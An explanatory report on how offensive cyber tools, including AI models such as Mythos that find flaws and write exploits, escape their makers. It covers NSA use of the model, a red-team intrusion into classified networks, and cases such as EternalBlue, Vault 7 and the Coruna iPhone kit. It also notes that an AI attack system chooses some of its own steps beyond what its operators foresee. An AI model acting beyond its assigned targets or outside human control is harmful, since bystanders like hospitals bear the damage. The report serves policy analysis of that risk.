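# Blowback from offensive AI: how cyber attack capabilities escape their makers, and rules for keeping or disclosing them

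## What offensive cyber tools are and who now builds them with AI

Offensive cyber tools are programs and procedures for getting into computers without the owner's permission. Intelligence agencies use them to copy documents and listen to calls, armed forces use them to disable equipment, and criminals use them to steal money or hold files to ransom. Writing a good one has long been slow work for a few specialists, but AI models now do much of this work. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, says its Mythos model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as Curry (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

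Blowback is harm that falls on a tool's maker, its allies or bystanders because someone built, kept or used the tool. The word comes from American intelligence jargon for the unforeseen results of covert operations. The best-known cyber case is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost and other states then used in worldwide attacks. An offensive AI capability is a model, together with the software that lets it act, that can find flaws, write exploits or carry out intrusions. It can cause blowback in the same ways and in some new ones.

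### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a firm, Northmoor, sells a file server to hospitals, shipping lines and ministries in forty countries. Each message sent to the server begins with a number giving its length, and the server sets aside that much memory. A programmer forgot to make the server check the number, so a message longer than its stated length overwrites whatever is stored next to the space set aside for it. This is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. As long as Northmoor does not know about the flaw, no fix exists, and the flaw is called a zero-day.

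An analyst at an intelligence agency finds the mistake in the server's software in March. At first she can only use it to crash the server. After some weeks she has a message that makes the server run her commands, and it works on every version that customers have. Working code like this is called an exploit. Her colleagues then add an implant, a hidden program that takes orders from outside, to keep their access after the first entry.

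The agency can now tell Northmoor about the flaw, normally before the public learns of it, so that the firm can repair the server (disclosure), or it can keep the flaw secret and use it (retention). A government's set procedure for making this choice is called an equities process. The American one is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

Suppose the agency keeps the flaw secret and uses it to read the files of three foreign ministries for a year. During that year, anyone else who notices the unchecked figure can break into any hospital that runs the same server. The next spring, a student notices it. Experts call it rediscovery when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already holds. The student tells Northmoor, and six weeks later the firm publishes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw.

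A patch protects only the machines that have it. One ministry installs it the same night, a hospital that cannot stop its server waits until August, and a shipping line that has forgotten it owns the machine never installs it. Meanwhile, attackers compare the old program with the new one to see which lines changed, then write their own exploits for the flaw the patch fixed. Northmoor's customers may therefore be in more danger in the month after the patch than in the month before.

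AI models can now do both of the analyst's jobs. According to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, the first version of Mythos can identify zero-days in code and turn them into working exploits by itself.

### How a cyber tool differs from a missile

In a February 2026 dispute over whether Anthropic could limit military use of its models, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon does not dictate how the armed forces use its missiles (*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). Whatever its merits as an argument about who should control military use, the comparison is a poor guide to blowback.

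Unlike a missile, an exploit can be stolen without going missing, because the thief only needs to copy it. The owner may keep using it for years without knowing that someone else has it too. The copy works as well as the original and can be copied again for free.

An exploit can also be recovered after use, unlike a missile, which destroys itself when it hits. The exploit arrives at the target as data, and if the target has kept records or notices the implant, its engineers can take the code apart. American forces routinely do this to their opponents' tools, and other countries can do the same to American ones. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told the Senate that US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, sent teams on more than two dozen missions in 2025 to search partner countries' networks for intruders. These missions often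 end with the public release of the malware the teams find.

Most targets run the same commercial software as everyone else, so a flaw that lets attackers into a ministry in Tehran usually lets them into one in Washington too. The agency that holds the flaw can hardly protect its own side in secret, because the real repair comes from the product's maker and anyone can download it, including the target. Some targets run equipment that nobody at home uses, such as a locally made telephone exchange, and in those cases the conflict between exploiting a flaw and fixing it mostly disappears.

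A missile is worse than a stolen exploit in one respect, because a patch can make the exploit useless on every machine that receives it, and no similar fix protects a city from explosives. The head of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, has called AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The New York Times reporters responded that only states held nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI and anyone can get it. Ratcliffe's comparison also leaves out the possibility of patching.

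### The four products of an offensive AI programme

A conventional hacking unit produces exploits and trains people to write them. A unit that works with AI also builds or borrows a model and the software around it. The exploits, people, model and software each leak and lose value in different ways.

| Product | What it is | What reduces its value |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of flaws and exploits | Notes on vulnerabilities, and code that uses them | Patches, one flaw at a time |
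| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them can run it | Better models elsewhere, and better defences |
| Software that lets the model act | Programs that give the model tools, memory, targets and limits | Changes in models and in target systems |
| Trained staff | People who can direct the model and judge its results | Time, and departures |

When Northmoor publishes its patch, the agency loses one item from the first row, but it can still use the model that found the flaw to look for another. Patches also shrink a thief's stock of stolen exploits, though a thief who has the model's weights and enough computing power can make more.

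An agency can use a model without holding its weights. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) says the NSA might use a service that the company controls, run a version inside a government environment, or receive access only to test the security of classified networks. A company that runs the service can also withdraw it. Running a version on government machines generally creates another copy of the weights to guard.

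The surrounding software can outlast any one model. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said the command is building infrastructure that lets operators switch between models, including, if they want one, "an open-source made-in-China model". Someone who stole only this software could likewise connect it to whatever model they had.

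### Who builds them

Intelligence agencies and military commands remain the main builders and buyers of offensive cyber tools. They also commission exploits and implants from contractors. Exploit brokers buy finished exploits from independent researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Brokers depend on the flaws staying secret, because an exploit loses most of its price once the product's maker learns of the flaw.

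AI laboratories also belong on this list. They run cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems, partly to decide whether the model is safe to release. A model that does very well in these tests is an offensive AI capability, whether or not anyone set out to build one. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and at first gave it to about 40 organisations. Government bodies also run tests. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* refers to the institute's finding that AI agents are making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios.

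Other developers were soon working on systems similar to Mythos. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, noted that OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and that the Chinese firm 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress with its own flaw-finding system. The commentary predicts that this class of capability will spread. By August 2026, Defense One was describing a growing family of such models from several developers. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, judges it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools will give more states and non-state groups the means to break into networks.

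### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and oversees the security of America's most sensitive government systems. It therefore has reasons both to keep software flaws secret and to get them fixed. It is part of the Defense Department, which declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026 because the company would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The NSA used Anthropic's strongest model anyway. Most of what the public knows about this comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

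Axios reported in April, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA had Mythos (*Scoop*, 2026). It was unclear how the agency was using the model, though most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. In May, unnamed officials told the New York Times that a classified contract to continue supplying the NSA was nearly complete, with a clause meant to prevent the model's use on Americans' data. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted that story as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The $9 billion was a secret funding request for the chips that spy agencies need to run the newest models, and Congress had not yet approved it.

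In June the Financial Times went further, reporting that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help adapt the model. It cited "people familiar with the arrangement". According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations. Other outlets retold the story with different degrees of confidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes offensive use as already under way, while Curry wrote that the agency had begun to explore it and that it was unclear whether Mythos had any part in live operations.

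A more dramatic claim from the same month probably rests on a misunderstanding. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official, again unnamed, told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Even by the official's account, the NSA had used the model against real networks.

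In August current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA's use of Mythos was "experimental". The agency was testing American military defences and looking for potential weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A senior official who had recently left government said giving Mythos up would have been "unilateral disarmament", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

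Named officials have said much less. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models", but did not say which ones the agency uses. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's cybersecurity chief talked in September about speeding up analysis that now takes days or weeks. Two newspapers, two months apart, reported that the NSA was preparing to use Mythos against foreign networks. This is likely true, though they may share some sources. Neither newspaper identified a foreign network that the NSA has entered using the model.

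### Cyber Command's AI budget

Cyber Command is separate from the NSA, though General Joshua Rudd leads both, and it is more open about its aims. Axios reported that 2026 is the first year the command has had dedicated funding for AI, but did not give an amount. Rudd said the command controls a total budget of nearly $4 billion, but did not specify how much of it is for AI. He told senators that the command uses AI in "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control", that it has a task force and a five-year plan for the technology, and that many of its pilot projects already affect operations.

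Novotny's job covers both offensive and defensive operations. When asked about the danger that an AI system might hit civilian infrastructure, he said existing military rules cover it, because a team that trains a model "to go hack an entire country" knows in advance about the hospitals and schools. He said the command is trying out different degrees of human oversight and would never release a tool with no human in control. These are statements of intent from the officer in charge of the programme, who gave no test results to support them.

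### Three routes of blowback

A thief or an employee with a grudge can take the tool, or a careless contractor can expose it, even if the maker has never used it. A minor case has already involved Mythos. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, records that unauthorised users were able to use the model through an outside contractor. The entry does not mention any copying of the weights.

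Others can copy an offensive cyber tool after it is used, even if its maker has perfect security, because the attack delivers the code to the people with the best reason to study it. The maker can only reduce this risk by using the tool less often or against targets that are unlikely to notice.

A tool can also act beyond its target, by spreading to machines its operators never chose or breaking something bystanders depend on. This can happen without anyone stealing or copying the tool. In older tools the cause was code someone had written in advance, but an AI system chooses some of its steps while it runs, so its operators may not know beforehand what it will affect.

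Rediscovery also causes blowback, when a criminal finds a flaw that a government has kept secret. It does not fit any of the routes above, because nothing escapes from the maker and the tool may never have run. The hospitals with Northmoor's server would have been just as exposed if the agency's analyst had never used her exploit.

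## Theft, leaks and resale of government hacking tools

In the Northmoor example, hospitals were open to attack by anyone who noticed the same flaw. The attackers who hit real hospitals in May 2017 used an exploit that the NSA had used for years and then lost, so they did not need to find a flaw themselves. The CIA and an American defence contractor have also lost tools, both to their own staff. More recently, an iPhone exploit kit that probably came from the same contractor reached a suspected Russian espionage group and Chinese criminals. Convictions have confirmed some of these accounts, while others rest on anonymous sources or similarities in code.

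### EternalBlue, from the NSA to WannaCry

EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. Anyone who could reach that service could run commands on the machine without a password or any mistake by its user. This made the exploit suitable for a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next on its own.

The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, which would put the discovery of the underlying flaw in early 2012 at the latest. Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* dates the discovery to some time before 2014 and attributes it to the US government, most likely the NSA. According to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, which recounts the Post's story, some officials discussed whether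 the flaw was dangerous enough to reveal. The agency kept it secret and went on using it.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA tools, starting with ones that attacked network equipment from makers such as Cisco and Fortinet. According to Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016), the FBI-led investigation was concentrating on the theory that an NSA employee or contractor had carelessly left these tools on a remote computer about three years earlier, and that Russian hackers had found them there. The person admitted the mistake soon after making it, but the NSA did not warn the manufacturers. It adjusted its sensors to look for anyone else using the tools, and because it detected no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, it did not feel obliged to tell the manufacturers.

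That was weak evidence of safety, because the sensors could register an attack only on a network they covered, and a thief who suspected monitoring could leave the tools unused. The manufacturers issued patches after the tools had become public, when any criminal could download them. Reuters relied on unnamed people close to the inquiry, and investigators had not ruled out a deliberate leak. Officials presumed that the Shadow Brokers worked for Russia but had not proved it.

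EternalBlue may have left the NSA by a different path. No prosecution or official report has explained how the Shadow Brokers got the Windows tools. emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* argued that the group had revealed a detailed list of the tools in advance, giving the NSA at least 96 days to warn Microsoft before their release.

The Post reported that the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, but gave no date. Microsoft published a patch on 14 March 2017 and later declined to confirm or deny that the NSA was its source. Most Microsoft bulletins credit whoever found the flaw, but this one credited nobody, which supports the Post's account. The timing supports it too, since Microsoft fixed a flaw the NSA had used for years just one month before the exploit became public. Microsoft told The Intercept in April that nobody except reporters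 had contacted it about the Shadow Brokers' material. Both accounts can be true if the NSA described the flaw without mentioning the group.

The Shadow Brokers released the Windows tools on Good Friday, 14 April. *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017) reported the first alarm, then added Microsoft's announcement late that night that it had already patched the flaws. The company's statement in Fortune (2017) was a little narrower, saying that "most of the exploits" already had patches, and older, unsupported versions of Windows, such as Vista, might still be exposed.

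WannaCry struck on 12 May, 28 days after the release and 59 days after the patch. It combined ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, with a worm that spread through EternalBlue. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. SC Magazine put the number above 300,000. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June another worldwide attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue.

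WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS), although its makers had not singled out the NHS. The ransomware locked 34 of the trusts out of devices. The other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, for example because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. Another 595 family doctors' practices lost access to devices. The auditors give an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five hospital trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption would have been worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" in the program that evening, which stopped WannaCry from locking more machines.

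The usual figure for the cost to the NHS is £92 million. It comes from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018), which breaks it down as follows:

| Cost to the NHS | During the attack | Aftermath, to June or July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost patient care | £19 million | none counted |
| IT support | £0.5 million | £72 million |

Nobody had collected costs systematically. For the largest item, the department had only a few anecdotal reports, so it used each organisation's size and the severity of its disruption to estimate how much IT work it would have needed. Almost four-fifths of the total therefore rests on an assumption. The total also excludes harm to patients' health.

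### Retention, the leak and missing patches

WannaCry depended on a flaw that had stayed secret for years, a leaked exploit and unpatched machines. The harm cannot be divided among these three causes by percentage, but we can ask what would have happened if each had been different.

If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, the company would probably have patched Windows XP as well, which it supported until 2014. Hospitals would have had five years to install the patch instead of 59 days, and many newer computers would have come with it installed. The National Audit Office found that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and had missed a recent patch. Far fewer would have missed one from 2012, though some machines would still have lacked it in 2017 because some owners never install updates.

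If the NSA had kept the flaw secret and its exploit, EternalBlue, safe, every Windows machine would have remained vulnerable, but WannaCry's makers would have needed another way to spread their program. The security company Symantec later found that someone had used an almost identical version of WannaCry without EternalBlue between February and April 2017, and that it reached only a small number of organisations.

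If every hospital had installed the March patch on time, WannaCry would have infected almost nothing in the NHS. NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling trusts to patch. It could not compel them, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had complied. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected even the unpatched machines.

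Hospital managers could control only the last step, patching, and many handled it badly. But an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret knows that many machines go months without patches, so it has to count their owners among the likely victims if the exploit gets out. Slow patching largely explains which organisations WannaCry hit, but the scale of the attack was due more to the leak and to the years when Microsoft could not fix the flaw because the NSA had not disclosed it.

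Although late, the NSA's warning also prevented a much worse outcome. When the Shadow Brokers published the Cisco and Fortinet tools in 2016, owners of that equipment had no patches to install. If the NSA had handled EternalBlue the same way, even the most careful Windows users would have had no patch in April 2017.

Microsoft blamed governments. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, written just after the attack, the company's president, Brad Smith, called for a rule requiring governments to report flaws to manufacturers "rather than stockpile, sell, or exploit them". Microsoft had its own reasons to say so, because its programmers had made the mistake and it gave ordinary Windows XP users a free patch only after WannaCry struck. But it produced the main patch before the exploit became public, and it could not have done so earlier without knowing about the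 flaw.

### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017, a week before Microsoft's patch, WikiLeaks began publishing CIA documents that it called Vault 7. They described tools for breaking into phones, computers and televisions. WikiLeaks published mainly manuals and internal notes and held back most of the working code, which is probably why no attack like WannaCry followed. The leak still harmed the CIA, because its targets could now read the descriptions and search their own machines for the tools.

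Joshua Schulte had been a programmer in the CIA unit that wrote the agency's hacking tools. He copied the collection in April 2016, after a long quarrel with colleagues and managers, and sent it to WikiLeaks. In 2020 a jury could not agree on the main charges, but a second jury convicted him in 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for espionage, computer hacking and other crimes, including child pornography offences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*, the theft was the largest data breach in the CIA's history. The route of this leak is the best established of any leak of government tools, because a jury heard the evidence and convicted him.

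In October 2017, an internal CIA task force sharply criticized the security failures that had made the theft easy. Senator Ron Wyden released parts of its report in 2020. The task force found that the unit had put building tools ahead of protecting its own systems. Staff shared administrators' passwords, the controls on portable drives did not work, and users kept access to old material indefinitely. The system recorded so little user activity that the agency could not tell how much Schulte had taken. The task force estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

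The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks nearly a year after it happened. The task force wrote that the agency might still not have known if the thief had instead passed the files to a hostile state and nobody had published them.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Peter Williams needed that kind of secrecy because he was selling hacking tools. He is Australian and had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA. By 2016 he had joined a company that later became Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits and other hacking tools only for the US government and its allies.

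Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* uses court documents to trace the scheme. In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor and approached Operation Zero, an exploit broker in St Petersburg. Their first contract was worth about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. He signed a separate contract for each tool, and was generally to be paid once the broker had confirmed that the code worked, with further payments if it kept working. For one tool he also promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, which is useful to a buyer because the seller may know how to repair an exploit that an update has broken. A December 2023 contract promised him $2 million, in line with a reward that Operation Zero had advertised publicly three months earlier.

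Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams had access to it. He copied files from the company's network in Washington and Sydney to a portable drive, moved them to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or his employer, and sent them to the broker.

In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. The tip probably came from the FBI. Williams became general manager that same month, and the company had him oversee the person investigating the loss. The investigation found no break-in. In February 2025 another employee learned from Williams, by video call, that he was suspended, and the company later dismissed him. A colleague told the dismissed employee that the company suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser, which he denies. The court documents do not address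 whether Williams was trying to shift the blame, so any answer is a guess.

Williams sold another tool for $500,000 in June 2025, although he knew that the FBI was investigating. He confessed in August when agents showed him their evidence. In October he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets and admitted stealing eight components over three years. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

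The sums in the case are less certain than the theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* quotes a prosecutor who said Williams sold the tools for "up to $4 million". The contracts were worth about that much, but the court documents show only that he received more than $1.3 million up front. The department puts Trenchant's loss at $35 million, which matches an estimate Williams himself gave the FBI for at least two of the tools. His lawyer complained that the defence had too little time to examine the company's claims about the damage. If the figures are even roughly right, Williams was paid a small fraction of what his employer lost.

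On the day Williams was sentenced, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. One of them, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government also used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time. The Treasury said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools "to at least one unauthorized user", as MeriTalk reported, but did not name the buyer. Williams himself had discovered a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold to the Russians, a sign that it had been resold, and he went on to sell at least one more tool.

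### Coruna

An iPhone has several layers of defence, so an attacker normally needs a chain of exploits. One runs code in the web browser, and others then escape the browser's restrictions and take over the operating system. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that make up five complete chains. The chains covered iOS 13.0, released in September 2019, through iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023. When someone opened a web page carrying the kit, the kit identified the phone's model and software and selected matching exploits.

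Google saw three users of the kit in 2025. In February it captured part of an exploit chain that a customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor was using in highly targeted operations. In the summer it found the kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, from local services to sellers of industrial equipment. A suspected Russian espionage group was using those sites to deliver the kit only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year a financially motivated group operating from China had placed it on a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance. These sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location, and looked for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

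In January 2024, Apple fixed the browser flaw used in the first captured chain, more than a year before Google saw the kit in use. Like WannaCry, Coruna therefore worked against people who had not installed an update. The kit also stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts many functions for security.

Google calls the kit's path between these users "unclear", though it suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. There is better evidence about who made Coruna. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) cites two former L3Harris employees who said that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Both knew the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously. L3Harris did not respond to a request for comment. Rocky Cole, co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, thinks Coruna is "very likely"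 a US government tool because it resembles other code publicly attributed to the United States. Google also found detailed notes in native English in the code.

The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) found a closer connection to an earlier operation. In 2023 it had discovered a spying campaign against the iPhones of dozens of its own employees, which it called Operation Triangulation. Google noticed that two of Coruna's exploits used the same flaws as that campaign. Kaspersky points out that this proved little on its own, because details of the flaws had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. Kaspersky then collected Coruna's code from links that still worked. It found that one exploit for the core of the operating system was an updated version of the one from Triangulation, and that four others used the same framework. It concluded that the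 same author had written them all.

Kaspersky was a victim of Triangulation and may have wanted to find its author, but other analysts can check its comparison against the code. Kaspersky did not name a government in its announcement. The comparison and the former employees' account together make it likely that Trenchant built at least part of Coruna. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) goes further and says TechCrunch reported the kit was "definitely of US origin", but TechCrunch wrote "likely".

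This evidence does not prove that Williams leaked Coruna. The dates fit, since he was selling Trenchant's tools from 2022 to 2025, and Operation Zero's customers include the Russian government. But the court documents do not describe the eight components he stole, and the first user Google saw was a customer of a surveillance vendor. Either that customer or the vendor could have passed the kit on without Williams. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* also notes the Williams case but says that how this kit leaked remains unclear.

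The Chinese group is less likely to have recovered the kit from an attacked phone. It once deployed a debug version, which revealed the exploits' internal code names and the name Coruna. Developers make debug versions for testing and would have little reason to send one to a target. The group's copy probably came, directly or through others, from someone who had the kit itself, such as an employee, a customer or a broker.

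### Hacking Team and DarkSword

Vendors that sell to a wider range of governments have also had their tools stolen. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, a company in Milan that sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies. The files included emails, customer lists, source code and zero-day exploits for Adobe Flash Player. Within days, criminals had added one of the Flash exploits to the ready-made kits they used against ordinary internet users.

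DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain that uses six flaws, spread without any publicly known theft. Three of the flaws were still zero-days when attackers used them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces its use from November 2025. One group used it against people in Saudi Arabia, and Google linked other uses in Turkey and Malaysia to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna against Ukrainians also adopted DarkSword.

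These users apparently started from the same code and adapted it. A comment in the Russian group's version suggests that its programmers did not know whether the chain still needed one of its parts. The simplest explanation for the shared code is that the developers sold the chain to several customers or that a customer resold it. Google has not named the developers, and it is not known whether they made DarkSword for a government.

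In March 2026 someone put a version of DarkSword on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could download it. CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reported that up to a quarter of all iPhones still ran iOS 18, which DarkSword attacks. Google had told Apple about the flaws in late 2025, and updated phones were safe. One security manager took the two kits as evidence that Apple's defences work, since neither could break into a phone with the latest software. Cole was more worried about resale, and said that AI makes exploit code easier to customise. The Chinese group that used Coruna may already have had help from AI, because Google found comments in its data-stealing program that looked as if a language model had written them.

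### Insiders, whole collections and late discovery

The known delays between a loss and its discovery are long:

| Holder | How the tools got out | When the holder found out |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, tools for network equipment | Probably a staff mistake in about 2013 | Knew of the exposure soon afterwards, but saw no sign of anyone using the tools before publication in 2016 |
| NSA, Windows tools | Unknown | Before the release of April 2017, exact date unknown |
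| CIA | A programmer, later convicted | After nearly a year, from WikiLeaks |
| Trenchant | A senior employee, later convicted | After about two and a half years, probably from the FBI |
| Hacking Team | An outside intruder | When the intruder published the files |

Schulte and Williams both had permission to use the networks they stole from, so measures that keep outsiders away, such as Trenchant's isolated network, offered little protection. Limits on how much one employee can copy, and records that a second person checks, would have been more useful. Even these might have failed, since Trenchant gave Williams a supervisory role in the inquiry into his own theft.

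The record may overstate the role of insiders, though. American prosecutors can arrest a programmer in New York or a manager in Washington, but a foreign intelligence officer who copies the same files from abroad is unlikely to appear in court, and the victim may never learn of the theft.

Most of these organisations also lost many tools at once. Agencies store exploits together so that operators can choose the right one for each target, which means anyone who copies the store can get years of work. Coruna's developers combined their exploits in one kit, so whoever obtained it got all five chains. Williams instead took his eight components one by one over three years. He was paid for each tool, so he had no reason to hand everything over at the start.

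Unlike a secret sale to a broker, publication at least tells manufacturers which flaws to repair. The further payments in Williams's contracts gave him a reason to want manufacturers to remain unaware of the flaws. The court documents do not identify the products that his eight components attacked.

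## How adversaries copy tools that are used against them

Schulte and Williams had to smuggle code out of guarded networks, but a target can get some of the same code because the attacker delivers it. "Once you have used the tool, it's out there," Major General Karl Gingrich of US Cyber Command said in 2019. According to CyberScoop's *U.S. Cyber Command knows its weapons may one day be used*, the command's deliberations before a mission include a "blowback assessment".

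### What a target can recover

Many organisations record the traffic on their networks. If an exploit arrived over the network, the recording may contain every message the attacker sent, including the one that triggered the flaw. In the Northmoor example, a ministry's engineers could notice a message longer than its stated length and work out which check the server lacked. If they also found the implant, they could study how it hid and received commands.

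Attackers encrypt their code and program it to delete itself. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Hackers Gonna Hack, Hack, Hack, Hack, Hack…* explains that these measures make the code harder to recover but not impossible. A program must sit in a computer's memory to run, and whoever owns the computer controls that memory. The article describes a switch on top of an Apple II that saved the contents of memory in a way the running program could not detect.

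Other countries' spies may also be watching the target. They break into a machine that foreign hackers have already entered, or into the servers those hackers work from, and copy the tools they find. Experts call this fourth-party collection. The Intercept (2017) reported that the NSA has a program for spotting other groups' tools on machines it has hacked. The hackers' servers sometimes also hold source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, which is much easier to change than the finished program on a victim's computer.

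### Code, flaws and methods

A group that recovers a tool can run the original code, perhaps inside a new wrapper. This takes little understanding, but it makes the copy easy to recognise. A more skilled group may use the tool only to find the flaw it exploits, then write its own exploit, which it can adapt to other versions of the product. A patch for the flaw works against both.

Copied methods stay useful longer than copied exploits, because patching a flaw doesn't stop a group that has learned how to keep an implant hidden for months. Buchanan (2016), in *The Dangerous Diffusion of Cyber Operations*, wrote that criminals who used to grab what they could and leave were learning to stay inside networks, as states had long done. Two former NSA hackers told The Intercept that the agency commonly copied techniques from foreign tools, though neither had seen it reuse the code. Studying an adversary's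 tools can also help defenders. American agencies examined Snake, a Russian implant, for at least eight years, and in 2023 they sent infected computers commands that made the implant overwrite parts of itself, according to Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time*.

It is hard to prove that one group learned a method from another, because there may be no shared code to compare. Techdirt recounts that the NSA was concerned Iran was learning from the attacks against it. The evidence was an intelligence assessment that mentioned Iran's August 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers. Researchers have better evidence when they can compare the code of two programs.

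### Buckeye

On 31 March 2016, the Chinese espionage group Buckeye, also called APT3, attacked a target in Hong Kong with a tool now known as Bemstour. An hour later, it used the same tool on an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) showed that Bemstour installed a variant of DoublePulsar, an implant that the Shadow Brokers released a year after these attacks. DoublePulsar came from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a team that most experts believe is part of the NSA.

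Bemstour used two Windows flaws, both zero-days at the time. EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, two of the NSA-linked exploits released by the Shadow Brokers, also used one of them. Buckeye had found the other itself. The group therefore reused code for the implant but wrote new code for the exploit.

Independent invention cannot explain the implant, because most of its code matched DoublePulsar. The exploit needed closer study, which Lechtik and Grossman (2019) carried out for the Israeli security company Check Point in *UPSynergy*. Windows file-sharing messages carry identification numbers that normally differ from one connection to the next, but Buckeye's programmers had written fixed numbers into the tool. They had also left in pieces of messages that the tool never used, and what looked like the name of a computer and its user. Programmers who worked from a recording of someone else's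 attack could easily leave such traces. Buckeye's own zero-day also suggests that the group worked from a recording, since a group that held the NSA's finished exploits would not have needed to find its own.

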